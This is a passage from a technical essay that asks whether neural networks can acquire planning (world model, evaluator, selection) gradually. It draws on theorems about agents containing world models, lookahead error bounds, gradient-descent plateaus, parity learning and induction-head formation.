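The false model of the right path fails when the objective changes. At a discount of 0.4, it gives 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 for going right, so the traveller goes right when it should go left. Replacing the evaluator would not help, because the world model never learned the actual delay.

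MuZero, the tree-search program, learns its model in a similar way. It is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, without having to reconstruct the board or screen. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues found that the learned model did not generalise well to evaluating unfamiliar policies, which limited how much further planning could improve the program's play. An engineer could easily remove the weights of MuZero's world model, so by that standard it is modular. But what those weights learned depends on the objective and on how the program played during training. A defender of the irreducibility argument who points to MuZero's separate parts would have to add that a world model trained this way was never independent of evaluation.

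### A theorem about capable agents

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent capable of reaching a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. Their theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, in which every state is reachable from every other and the chances of moving between them never change. The agent sees the full state, has at least two possible actions and does not choose at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or either-or combinations of such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest that any agent could achieve. An agent with δ = 0 is perfect, and one with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least half as often as a perfect agent.

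The proof extracts a world model by asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose a step to the right at a slippery square succeeds with probability 0.7. The agent's goal is to try this step ten times and get either at most r successes or more than r, and its first action commits it to one of the two. For r = 6, the chance of at most six successes is about 35%, so a perfect agent bets on more than six. For r = 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62%, so it bets on at most seven. The switch between 6 and 7 shows that the typical number of successes is 7 out of 10, so the probability of success is roughly 0.7. Nobody has to look inside the agent or watch it take the step. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a full model of the dynamics.

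If the true probability is p, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.7 and a perfect agent, this is about 0.22 at depth 10 and 0.065 at depth 101. With δ = 0.5, it is about 0.092 at depth 101. Even for a poor agent, the error becomes as small as one likes at sufficient depth, as long as δ is below 1. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that handles only immediate goals can be perfect while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

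They tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The average error was still low, and as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, it fell at about the rate the theorem suggests.

The theorem establishes that a capable agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent has a component that predicts. Richens and colleagues say that the model is in the policy and that they do not prove the agent uses it to plan. In the version of the paper called *General agents need world models*, they write that general agents "are world models", where the other version has "contain". "Are" fits the proof well because the procedure uses the whole policy and never locates a model within it.

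The procedure could also recover the transition probabilities from a lookup table, even though nothing in the table predicts anything when the agent acts. The table would need one stored bet for each test goal, and the proof needs only about n × (number of actions) × (number of states)² of them, or around 100,000 for the experimental environment at depth 50. No practical table could cover *all* possible goals, because their number grows enormously with depth. An agent that could reach all of them would have to compute its answers, which it could do with separate parts or with something like the map of numbers.

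The theorem makes a world model unavoidable for a general agent, but this doesn't necessarily support the irreducibility argument. The bound tightens smoothly, so an agent that handles slightly deeper goals needs only a slightly better model. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training builds the model before, after or together with the rest of the planner.

### Extensions in 2026

Several papers have since relaxed the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.5, an agent could decide every either-or bet by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents, with an error that shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

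His result for agents that cannot see the full state holds even if every state looks the same. In that case, an optimal agent can place its first bet correctly and then move at random, because the goals have no time limit and random movement eventually reaches the right square often enough. Cifuentes remarks that the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. Its policy contains accurate transition probabilities, but after the first action it does nothing that resembles planning.

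Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenge the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if a deterministic agent acts only on the current state and the goal, and is less than optimal, it will break any fixed failure rate below 1 at some depth. They therefore certify an agent's world model one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. For δ below one half, the error is at most

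1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For the slippery step, with n = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.06. Their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but cannot discover an unknown one. They also observe that an agent often succeeds with a completely wrong model of dynamics that do not matter to its tasks. Value equivalence describes this situation, which limits what one can infer from success at a narrow task.

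*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over test goals and allows random choices and hidden states. One of its results, "informational modularity", proves less about whether planning is modular or entangled than its name suggests. It applies to an agent whose tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about doors and questions about keys. If the agent's memory confuses two histories that call for opposite, confident bets, the agent must lose some of those bets. To perform well on average, the agent must therefore remember the distinctions that each block needs. For example, if a block makes up half the tests, the correct bets have at least a 75% chance of winning and the agent's average shortfall is 1%, such confusions can affect at most 6% of the cases in that block.

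But the memory does not need a separate part for each block. A single variable with four values can record both whether a door is open and whether the traveller has a key, and disabling that variable destroys both records. Nayebi's result concerns what information a memory must contain and does not determine how the network arranges it.

Later work has kept to the weaker reading of these theorems. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) cites both Richens and colleagues and Nayebi as linking general goal-directed behaviour to "implicitly learning a world model", under formal assumptions about goals and environments.

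### Heuristics mixed with search

Capable behaviour does not show how a network is organised, so some researchers have argued from the design of the networks. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post on an AI safety forum from a research programme's winter 2022 cohort, argues against expecting a distinct "optimization module" in transformers, the design behind most language models, or in convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It predicts "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities" instead. It compares this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a systematic search and relies on habits shaped by years of searching.

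A systematic search repeats the same operation many times, but information passes through a transformer's layers only once for each output, so the network would need a copy of the operation in several layers. The post's main argument is that compressed heuristics would be a better use of those layers, particularly since a network can use the same activations for many purposes at once. Layers could still divide up a limited search, with some proposing actions and later ones assessing them. On this view, mesa-optimization increases gradually from one generation of models to the next.

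The post makes testable predictions. Networks trained to play chess, solve mazes, or solve small optimization problems, such as packing the most valuable items into a knapsack of limited capacity, should not rediscover the standard step-by-step algorithms. A language model should also use different circuits for chess and Go, even though the same search algorithm could play both.

Commenters doubted the argument about space. One replied that if a network can do so much at once, it has room for a copy of a general search process in every layer, especially if that process lowers the loss on many tasks. They also expected a network with enough layers to learn the standard knapsack algorithm, and one of the post's authors said that finding this would change their view considerably. Another commenter cited experiments in which transformers seemed to refine an estimate from layer to layer, much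 as an iterative algorithm would. The post also says that its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence, which reuse the same weights. The Sokoban network is one of these.

The post treats "messy" and "not modular" as nearly the same thing, but an algorithm can be one without the other. It calls an algorithm clean if it would be easy to write as a short program or if it repeats one simple step. The map of numbers is clean in this sense but not modular, because its connections combine prediction with discounting. A network could also be messy and modular if it predicted with one untidy collection of heuristics and evaluated with another, and a researcher could disable either collection without harming the other. The irreducibility argument would apply to that network as much as to a tidy planner. The post's better challenge to the argument is its claim that search-like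 abilities can improve gradually, which depends on whether a small amount of lookahead, scored by a rough evaluator, already leads to better choices.

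## Whether a little lookahead and a rough evaluation already help

The third premise of the irreducibility argument is partly a claim about tasks. It implies that an incomplete planner collects no more reward than a network that does not plan. We can check this by calculating how much reward incomplete planners would collect, leaving aside for now whether training would find them. An incomplete planner can have all three functions but perform them badly, by predicting only a few steps, guessing the value of what comes after, and choosing by the resulting scores.

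### The fork with partial lookahead

At the fork, the left-hand reward of 1 is two steps away and the right-hand reward of 2 is three. Suppose the traveller's network predicts two steps correctly and adds up the discounted rewards within them, but has no evaluator for the situations where its lookahead ends. It computes 0.9 for the left and 0 for the right, so the traveller goes left. With one step of lookahead, it would compute 0 for both paths and the traveller would choose at random, for an expected discounted reward of 1.26. Adding the second step therefore lowers the traveller's expected reward from 1.26 to 0.9, and adding a third raises it to 1.62.

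A rough evaluator changes this. After two steps to the right, the traveller is one step from a reward of 2, so the true value of that situation is 2. If the evaluator estimates it as v, the right path scores 0.9² × v, which is higher than the left path's 0.9 when v is above 1.11. An estimate of 1.2 is 40% too low but still leads to the correct choice. The evaluator must also not overrate the left path, where nothing remains after the second step. If all its estimates are within e of the truth, the traveller will always go right if e is below 0.44.

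At this one fork, raising the estimate from 0.5 to 1 achieves nothing, and raising it from 1.1 to 1.2 achieves everything. But suppose the traveller meets many forks. The right-hand reward is always 2, and the left-hand reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 4. The traveller sees the left-hand reward by looking two steps ahead, and goes right whenever that reward is below 0.9v. This happens at a fraction 0.225v of the forks. At those forks it gets 1.62 instead of an average of 0.405v, so its overall average is

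1.8 + 0.225v × (1.62 − 0.405v).

| Evaluator's estimate v (true value 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 2.07 |
| 1.5 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 2.16 |

With v = 0 the traveller always goes left, which is better than always going right. Every small increase in v helps, and the first increases help most. With an evaluator that outputs half the true value, the traveller gets three quarters of the available gain.

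Each fork still has a threshold, but the thresholds are at different values of v, so a slightly better estimate corrects the choice at a few more forks. The gain begins at v = 0 only because some left-hand rewards are close to 0. If all the left-hand rewards were between 1 and 4, no estimate below 1.11 would change any choice.

### How depth and evaluator error trade off

A standard bound from reinforcement learning theory covers far more than forks. Suppose an agent predicts h steps ahead without error, scores the situations it reaches with an evaluator that is off by at most e, takes the first action of the best plan, and then plans again from its new position. If the discount is g, its total discounted reward falls short of the best possible by at most

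2gʰe / (1 − g).

An error of e at the end of the lookahead shrinks to gʰe when the agent discounts it back to the present, so each action's score is off by at most gʰe. At worst, the best action looks gʰe worse than it is and another looks gʰe better, and the agent loses 2gʰe by choosing the wrong one. It can make a mistake of this size at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2gʰe(1 + g + g² + …) = 2gʰe/(1 − g).

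The formula also follows from two published results. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) starts its analysis from Singh and Yee's bound for one step of lookahead, 2ge/(1 − g). *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) shows that looking h steps ahead amounts to looking one step ahead with a better evaluator, whose error is at most gʰ⁻¹e. Putting that error into Singh and Yee's bound gives the formula. The error shrinks in the same way in games between opponents, where *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) proves that a search of depth D leaves at most gᴰ times the evaluator's error in the final score.

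With g = 0.9 and e = 1, the bound is 18 at depth 1, 14.6 at depth 3 and 11.8 at depth 5. Halving the evaluator's error at depth 1 lowers the bound to 9, while deeper lookahead alone would have to reach depth 8 to get it that low. Improving either the lookahead or the evaluator tightens the guarantee, even when the other is incomplete.

These are upper bounds, though, and often very loose. If every reward is between 0 and 1, no agent can collect more than 10 in total, so a bound of 18, 14.6 or even 11.8 rules nothing out. A falling bound doesn't guarantee better choices either. The traveller with no evaluator at the original fork in effect estimates every value as 0, so its largest error is 2. Its bound falls from 36 at depth 1 to 32.4 at depth 2, but its expected reward also falls, from 1.26 to 0.9.

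Suppose the evaluator correctly estimates how much reward the agent would collect by continuing its current behaviour, however poor that behaviour is. Efroni and colleagues also prove that an agent that chooses by lookahead of any depth then does at least as well as before from every situation, and better from at least one unless its behaviour was already optimal.

For example, suppose the right-hand path has a second junction after its first step, where one branch leads to the reward of 2 and the other to a dead end. A traveller that turns at random at both junctions has an expected reward of 0.855. An accurate evaluator of this traveller gives the second junction a value of 0.9, since half of the traveller's visits there end without a reward. One step of lookahead at the fork then scores left at 0.9 and right at 0.81, so the traveller goes left and gets 0.9, a small improvement. With the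 same evaluator, two steps of lookahead reach past the second junction and score right at 1.62, so the traveller goes right and gets 1.62. The theorem requires an accurate evaluator, but an agent can measure the value of its current behaviour from experience without knowing what the best behaviour would be.

According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, plays much better with search than its trained network does alone, because long lookahead corrects the network's imperfect evaluations. The backgammon program TD-Gammon also plays much better when it simulates long continuations of the game before moving. Programmers added the lookahead to both programs, so these results are evidence that lookahead helps in these games, but they don't show whether training would build it.

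The same work compares one step of lookahead to one step of Newton's method, which solves equations by successive approximation. Close to the solution, a Newton step typically leaves an error roughly proportional to the square of the previous one. The traveller's average shortfall at the varied forks follows the same pattern, at 0.091 × (2 − v)². Halving the evaluator's error therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter, but only halves the general bound.

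When future rewards aren't discounted, doubling the lookahead depth can help as much as halving the error in the values. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) considers tasks that last a fixed number of steps, H, and a method that calculates values backwards from the end of the task, h steps at a time. If each round adds an error of at most e, the result falls short of optimal by at most 2He/h. There are H/h rounds, so doubling h halves the number of times an error can enter.

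### When the world model is wrong too

So far we have assumed that the agent's predictions are perfect. If a world model has a 95% chance of being right about each step, it gets a whole five-step prediction right about 77% of the time, but a twenty-step prediction only about 36%. So although deeper lookahead reduces the harm from a bad evaluator, it increases the harm from a bad world model.

Sikchi and colleagues combined both errors in one bound. Let m be the world model's error, meaning the largest amount by which it misstates the probability of any outcome of a single step. Let R be the largest possible reward and V the largest value the evaluator can give. If the agent finds the best plan according to its model, its shortfall is at most

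2(C + gʰe) / (1 − gʰ), where C = m × (R × (g + 2g² + … + (h − 1)gʰ⁻¹) + hgʰV).

The denominator differs from the earlier one because their proof assumes an agent that carries out all h planned steps before planning again. The evaluator's errors can then affect its choices only once every h steps. With a perfect world model, and with g = 0.9 and e = 1, the bound at depth 5 is 2.9 for this agent and 11.8 for the agent that replans at every step.

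If the world model can be wrong by up to one percentage point, with R = 1 and V = 10, five steps of lookahead with a rough evaluator (e = 1) have a bound of 4.7, far below the 18 for a single step with correct predictions. With a good evaluator (e = 0.1), the five-step bound is 2.1 and the one-step bound is 1.8, so the longer lookahead has the weaker guarantee. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead is beneficial when the evaluator's errors outweigh the world model's, and they report large gains from it on simulated robots. This analysis counts against the third premise, which treats lookahead as useless until a good evaluator exists, because it implies that lookahead helps most when the evaluator is poor.

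Deeper planning can hurt even when computation is unlimited. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied planners whose world model comes from limited data, and shortened the planning horizon by lowering the discount factor. They found that a planner with a shorter horizon can find a better policy than one with the true horizon, which could not happen if the model were exact. Jiang and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting. A longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from, and some of these look good only because of chance errors in the model.

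So a network with a crude world model may do best with a little lookahead, and benefit from more as the model improves. The right amount can also vary within a single task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each situation and looks further ahead where the model is reliable. It learned more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

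Value equivalence allows a world model to be very inaccurate in ways that don't matter. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six don't, such as the position of a wandering object. Wang and colleagues added noise to a perfect world model's predictions of one group or the other. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose errors were all in irrelevant numbers, and 37% with the one whose errors were mostly in relevant numbers.

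Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm either, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square. In tests at depths 1, 2 and 4, larger errors did more damage the deeper the planner looked. Deeper lookahead usually helps by correcting errors in the evaluation, but this planner's evaluator was exact, so extra depth could only add prediction errors.

One of their results supports the irreducibility argument. They trained a network to predict the grid from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that an agent who picks up the key is then carrying it. It therefore predicted that the door would stay shut and that every plan for reaching the goal would fail, and the agent never succeeded. When every good plan depends on one event, a world model that gets that event wrong may be no more useful than having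 no model, even if it is right about nearly everything else.

### A game built from a hash function

A more extreme case comes from an online discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' work on mesa-optimizers. One participant claimed that heuristics alone are enough for any level of performance. Another replied with a game that uses SHA-256, a hash function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Changing one letter of the text gives an apparently unrelated string, and no one knows how to predict the new string without computing it.

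The second participant proposed a game in which heuristics seemingly cannot replace a tree search. The game starts with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds an A or a B to the end, and the hash of the new string replaces it. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. The participant also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string. The random start matters because players who start from an empty string can face only 1,023 positions, and a table could store the best letter for each.

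The game also looks like an ideal case for the third premise. A player who looks three turns ahead from the start knows exactly which strings are reachable, but nothing about those strings indicates which are promising, so an evaluator has no features to learn from. An approximate world model doesn't help either, because one wrong bit in a predicted string makes every later prediction worthless.

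Yet partial lookahead helps in the one-player version. A player who looks just one turn ahead learns nothing for nine turns, but on the tenth sees both possible results and picks a winning one if there is one. If we treat the hashes as coin tosses, this raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75%. A player who looks two turns ahead sees four possible results on the ninth turn and wins about 94% of the time. Looking three turns ahead raises the chance to 99.6%. The only evaluator the player needs is the rule that a first bit of 1 wins.

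These gains disappear in a stricter version of the game, where the player chooses only the first letter and ten rounds of hashing follow. Looking ahead one round, or even nine, leaves the chance of winning at 50%, while looking ahead all ten raises it to 75%. In this task, the third premise is true. Even in the original game, where lookahead can grow one turn at a time, the player must be able to compute the full hash function before looking ahead one turn helps.

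The participant who had defended heuristics replied that the claim was about realistic tasks, but admitted to not yet knowing how to define them. The other answered that machine learning, if it counts as realistic, seems hard to do without search. The first replied that people learn reasonably well without "search", at least on some definitions of the word. Without a definition of "realistic", we cannot tell from this exchange which tasks behave like the hash game.

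In the same discussion, a parent gave another example, closer to ordinary tasks, of a child learning logic puzzles. On a new puzzle the child relied on trial and error with a lot of backtracking. With practice she recognised promising positions earlier, and sometimes saw the solution immediately. Harder levels then forced her back to trial and error. Here a better evaluator saves some of the search at every stage, which is possible because puzzle positions, unlike hashes, resemble one another.

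### Which tasks reward partial planning

The examples suggest some conditions that could replace the word "realistic". Similar situations should have similar values, so that an evaluator can be roughly right from a few features. In chess, for instance, a material advantage usually helps, whatever the exact position. Stakes should vary from case to case, as the left-hand rewards did, so that a small improvement in the estimates changes some choices. Prediction errors should also be tolerable, which they were not for the key in Wang and colleagues' grid.

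Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, formally studied which properties of a task limit how much an agent with an accurate world model loses by planning over a short horizon. Some of these depend only on the rewards and others only on the dynamics. One relevant property is how much the value function varies between situations. If all situations are about equally good, an agent loses little by ignoring where its actions will eventually lead.

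But a task where shallow planning loses very little also leaves little to gain from planning more deeply. For each added step of lookahead to improve performance, the task needs rewards at many different distances. Suppose each fork has a single reward on one of its two paths, equally likely to be at any distance from one to ten steps. A traveller that can't evaluate the positions where its lookahead ends takes the correct path when the reward is within range and guesses otherwise. It chooses correctly 50% of the time with no lookahead, 55% with one step, 75% with five and 100% with ten. If every reward were ten steps away, the first nine steps of lookahead would add nothing.

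## Whether gradient descent can acquire parts that work only together

When every reward is ten steps away, the third premise of the irreducibility argument is true. The argument then depends on its fourth premise, that gradient descent builds only what lowers the loss now. We can test that premise on its own by also granting the second premise and supposing that a planner has three separate parts that are useless without one another. Gradient descent might still build all three, because each part can be present in a weak form.

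### A product of three factors

A toy network with three weights illustrates the difference. The weights a, b and c stand for its world model, evaluator and selection mechanism. Its output is the product abc, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². If each weight is either 0 or 1, the loss is 0 when all three are 1, while the other seven combinations output 0 and have a loss of ½. So the second and third premises are true of this network.

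Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate equal to the remaining error times the product of the other two weights. For b, the rate is (1 − abc) × ac. If a and c are 1 and b is 0, this rate is 1 and b starts growing immediately, so a single missing part doesn't block training. If b and c are both exactly 0, all three rates are 0 and the network never learns.

Real networks usually start with small random weights, which are almost never exactly 0. Suppose all three weights start at 0.01, and one unit of time is 100 steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. A version with two factors, ab, reaches half the correct output after ½ ln 9,999, or about 4.6 units. With three factors, each weight at first grows at a rate of 0.01² = 0.0001, and the network takes about 99 units. With four factors, it would take about 5,000. If the weights start at 0.001 instead, two factors take about 6.9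 units and three take about 1,000.

For most of this time the loss hardly changes, a stretch researchers call a plateau. But the slope there is never exactly zero, and each small step lowers the loss slightly. The fourth premise is therefore true of this network, and so is the conclusion that gradient descent cannot build the planner one component at a time. Gradient descent builds all three components at the same time, which the conclusion does not rule out.

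Some details of training could make the plateau much harder to leave. For example, if one of the three weights starts at −0.01, the product is negative and all three weights at first shrink towards 0. If they started at exactly the same size, they get stuck there. Otherwise, the smallest crosses 0 and all three then grow.

A penalty on large weights, which many training procedures include, is a more serious problem. Suppose the penalty shrinks each weight at a rate of 0.02 times its size. When each weight is 0.01, the penalty pulls it down at a rate of 0.0002, while the slope of the original loss pushes it up at only 0.0001. The weights therefore shrink to 0, and the network never learns, however long training lasts. With two factors instead of three, the loss would push each weight up at 0.01, which easily overcomes the same penalty. A defender of the irreducibility argument could therefore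 say that three weak parts may disappear before they become useful.

### Adding a little partial usefulness

Suppose instead that each part helps slightly on its own, as it might if prediction and evaluation were blended. We can represent this by adding 0.1(a + b + c) to the output. Each weight then starts growing at a rate of about 0.1, roughly a thousand times faster than without this term.

| Output of the network | Time to reach half the correct output |
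|---|---|
| ab | 4.6 |
| abc | 99 |
| abc + 0.01(a + b + c) | 14 |
| abc + 0.1(a + b + c) | 4.0 |

When the last network's output reaches 0.5, the product abc still contributes about 0.3 and the added term about 0.2. The added term also overcomes the penalty that kept the three weak weights from growing.

This calculation shows how little partial usefulness would be enough, but it assumes that planning has some. The added term could also be harmful, just as looking two steps ahead without an evaluator made the traveller at the fork do worse than chance. If the term is −0.1(a + b + c), the weights fall below 0 and settle near −0.32, where the output is only about 0.06. They stay there until the differences between them grow large enough for them to move away.

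### Plateaus in real networks

The two-factor version of the toy model comes from a theory of real, though simplified, networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. They showed that, from suitable starting weights, such a network learns each independent pattern in its data by the same equation as the product ab. If s is the strength of the pattern, the time the product takes to grow from u₀ to u is

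(1/2s) × ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ].

With s = 1, u₀ = 0.0001 and u = 0.5, this gives the 4.6 units above. Stronger patterns take less time to learn, so a network can learn one pattern while it is still on the plateau for another. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, a non-linear network trained on the same task behaved similarly, although they warned that this similarity probably depends on the task.

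In the toy model, the point where all the weights are 0 is a saddle. The slope there is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and not in others, as at the top of a mountain pass. If a network starts near a saddle, its weights change slowly at first because the slope is almost zero.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended the calculation to deep networks with smooth non-linear units. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the other layers start at normal size. As ε shrinks, the time the network takes to leave its first plateau doesn't grow if r is 1, grows like log(1/ε) if r is 2, and grows like 1/εʳ⁻² if r is 3 or more. The toy model follows the same pattern. The network's width and total depth change this time only by a constant factor, so the delay depends mainly on how many layers start with small weights.

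Rawal and DeWeese's theorem requires the inputs to have some simple correlation with the correct output from the start, and it assumes initial weights that already point slightly the right way. Under these conditions, they found that several features of the target leave the first plateau together, in fixed proportions. They also point out that training stops when the computing budget runs out, so a network may lack an ability that longer training would have given it. This suggests a weaker version of the irreducibility argument, in which a network can learn to plan but would take too long to do so.

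Many networks pass through several plateaus during training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes training as movement from one saddle to the next. At each saddle, a large network behaves like one with fewer units, then starts using one or a few more. These units can be neurons, the filters of an image-recognition network or the attention heads of a transformer. Zhang and colleagues proved that such saddles and the paths between them exist in a broad class of networks. Their argument that gradient descent follows these paths is partly heuristic and focuses on two-layer models.

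The theory of deeper networks is incomplete. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied how networks built from a common type of unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs, leave their first saddle. They found that the best direction of escape is especially simple in the deeper layers, where one pattern of weights dominates. But *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists the behaviour of deeper networks throughout training as an open problem. No existing theorem gives the time a large network would take to learn to plan.

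### Staircases and parity

In the toy model, gradient descent only has to strengthen three weights that are already in the right places. In a real network, it also has to find which input features matter. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studies how long this takes when the features are useful only in combination.

They compare two targets. Each example has d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, but only four of them, z₁ to z₄, affect the answer:

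- staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- bare product: z₁z₂z₃z₄

The product alone is a *parity* function. It is +1 if an even number of the four inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. Knowing three of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, because the fourth is equally likely to keep or flip the sign of their product.

A network can learn the staircase in roughly d training steps. The staircase's output correlates with z₁ by itself, so the network learns to use z₁ first. The term z₁z₂ then makes z₂ easy to find, and so on. The bare product has no intermediate terms to learn from and takes roughly d³ steps. With d = 100 inputs, that is about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the product, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

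Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by the *leap* of a target. When the target's terms are put in an order, each term introduces some number of new inputs. The leap is the largest of these numbers, in the order that makes the largest number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the bare product a leap of 4. The target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ also has a leap of 4, because its last term introduces four new inputs. A target with a leap of k takes roughly dᵏ⁻¹ steps to learn if k is at least 2, and roughly d steps if k is 1.

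A single intermediate term can greatly shorten training. The product of six inputs has a leap of 6 and takes roughly d⁵ steps to learn, where d is the total number of inputs, or 10 billion steps with 100 inputs. Adding the product of the first three of those six inputs to the target reduces the leap to 3 and the time to about 10,000 steps.

In one experiment, a network with 300 neurons and 100 inputs learned a target function with four terms, which introduced one, four, four and five new inputs in turn. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each term that introduced more than one new input.

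The general rule is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks with inputs that follow a bell curve, for a particular class of targets and with some changes to the usual training procedure. Their proof covers movement from saddle to saddle only when the leaps get larger as training proceeds. They also exclude certain targets with special coefficients, since some of those with a leap of 1 are harder to learn than the rule predicts. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) describes a larger class, hierarchical staircase functions, that includes the original staircases and, with some restrictions, targets with a bounded leap.

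Parity is the best case for the irreducibility argument, because its parts are uninformative until they are together. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that networks with one hidden layer fail to learn fixed parities, with a guarantee of failure that strengthens exponentially with the number of inputs in the product. But Daniely and Malach showed in 2020 that parity becomes easier if the inputs are biased. For example, if each of the four inputs is +1 three quarters of the time, the product is +1 about 56% of the time when z₁ is +1 and 44% of the time when z₁ is −1. Each input then gives a hint about the answer that gradient descent can use.

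The difficulty of learning therefore depends much more on how many things must be right together than on whether any must. A product of three inputs out of 100 takes roughly 10,000 steps to learn, which is very few for modern training, but a product of 20 would be infeasible. Planning has three functions, but each may need many features and weights, so the number of functions is a poor measure of the difficulty. Defending the irreducibility argument would require showing that planning takes a large leap and that ordinary tasks have no simpler terms to break it up. Rewards at many different distances could provide such terms, much as rewards for simpler functions did for the digital organisms.

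### Induction heads

Language models contain a well-studied mechanism that seems to need two parts. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In a transformer, units called attention heads copy information from one position in the sequence to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, explains how two of these heads complete a repeated pattern. Suppose a model has read A B C A B and has to predict the next token. One head, the *previous-token head*, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C also records that B came before it. A head in a later layer, the *induction head*, starts from the second B, searches for a position that records a preceding B, finds C and copies it to the output.

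The induction head has nothing to match against without the previous-token head, and only the induction head uses the information about preceding tokens to make this prediction. This mutual dependence looks very much like the third premise.

Yet transformers do learn the mechanism, and quite suddenly. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form during a short period in which language models also become much better at using information from earlier in the text. They found no scheduled change in training that could explain the timing, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same transition. After the transition, the models were worse at predicting a token when the text broke an earlier pattern, as expected from a mechanism that predicts repetition.

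They also changed the architecture so that heads could use information about the previous token without a separate head to supply it. The sudden improvement then came earlier, and even single-layer models learned the mechanism. This suggests that the need for two heads in different layers accounts for part of the delay.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated the delay by supplying parts of the mechanism artificially. They trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled characters, then a third from the same class as one of them, and the network had to give the matching label. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. The basic version used 50 classes of characters and five labels.

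At first, the network learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which raised its accuracy from 20% to 50%. After a plateau at this level, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with some computations fixed in their correct form from the start, using a version of the network with only one head in its second layer:

| What the researchers supplied | How the network learned the rest |
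|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 training steps |
| The previous-token head's choice of where to look | Much the same |
| The complete previous-token operation | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 75,000 steps |
| The copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a transition lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token operation and the copying | Nearly smooth improvement |
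| Everything except the copying | Smooth improvement, with no plateau |

They concluded that three subcircuits have to develop together: one records the previous token, one finds the match and one copies the label. They explained the plateau with the same kind of product as the toy model, using lists of numbers in place of a, b and c. The induction head does both the matching and the copying, so counting the two heads would have undercounted the parts that are needed together.

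The part that delayed learning also varied with the task. Adding classes of characters made the matching slower to learn but not the copying, while adding labels did the reverse.

These experiments are good evidence that gradient descent can acquire parts that work mainly in combination. In the ordinary training run, the network learned the whole mechanism without being given any part of it. The experiments don't show that each part was completely useless alone. Singh and colleagues say only that this is presumably true of the two heads. Early in training, the first-layer heads directly helped to lower the loss, perhaps through simpler rules about which tokens go together. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

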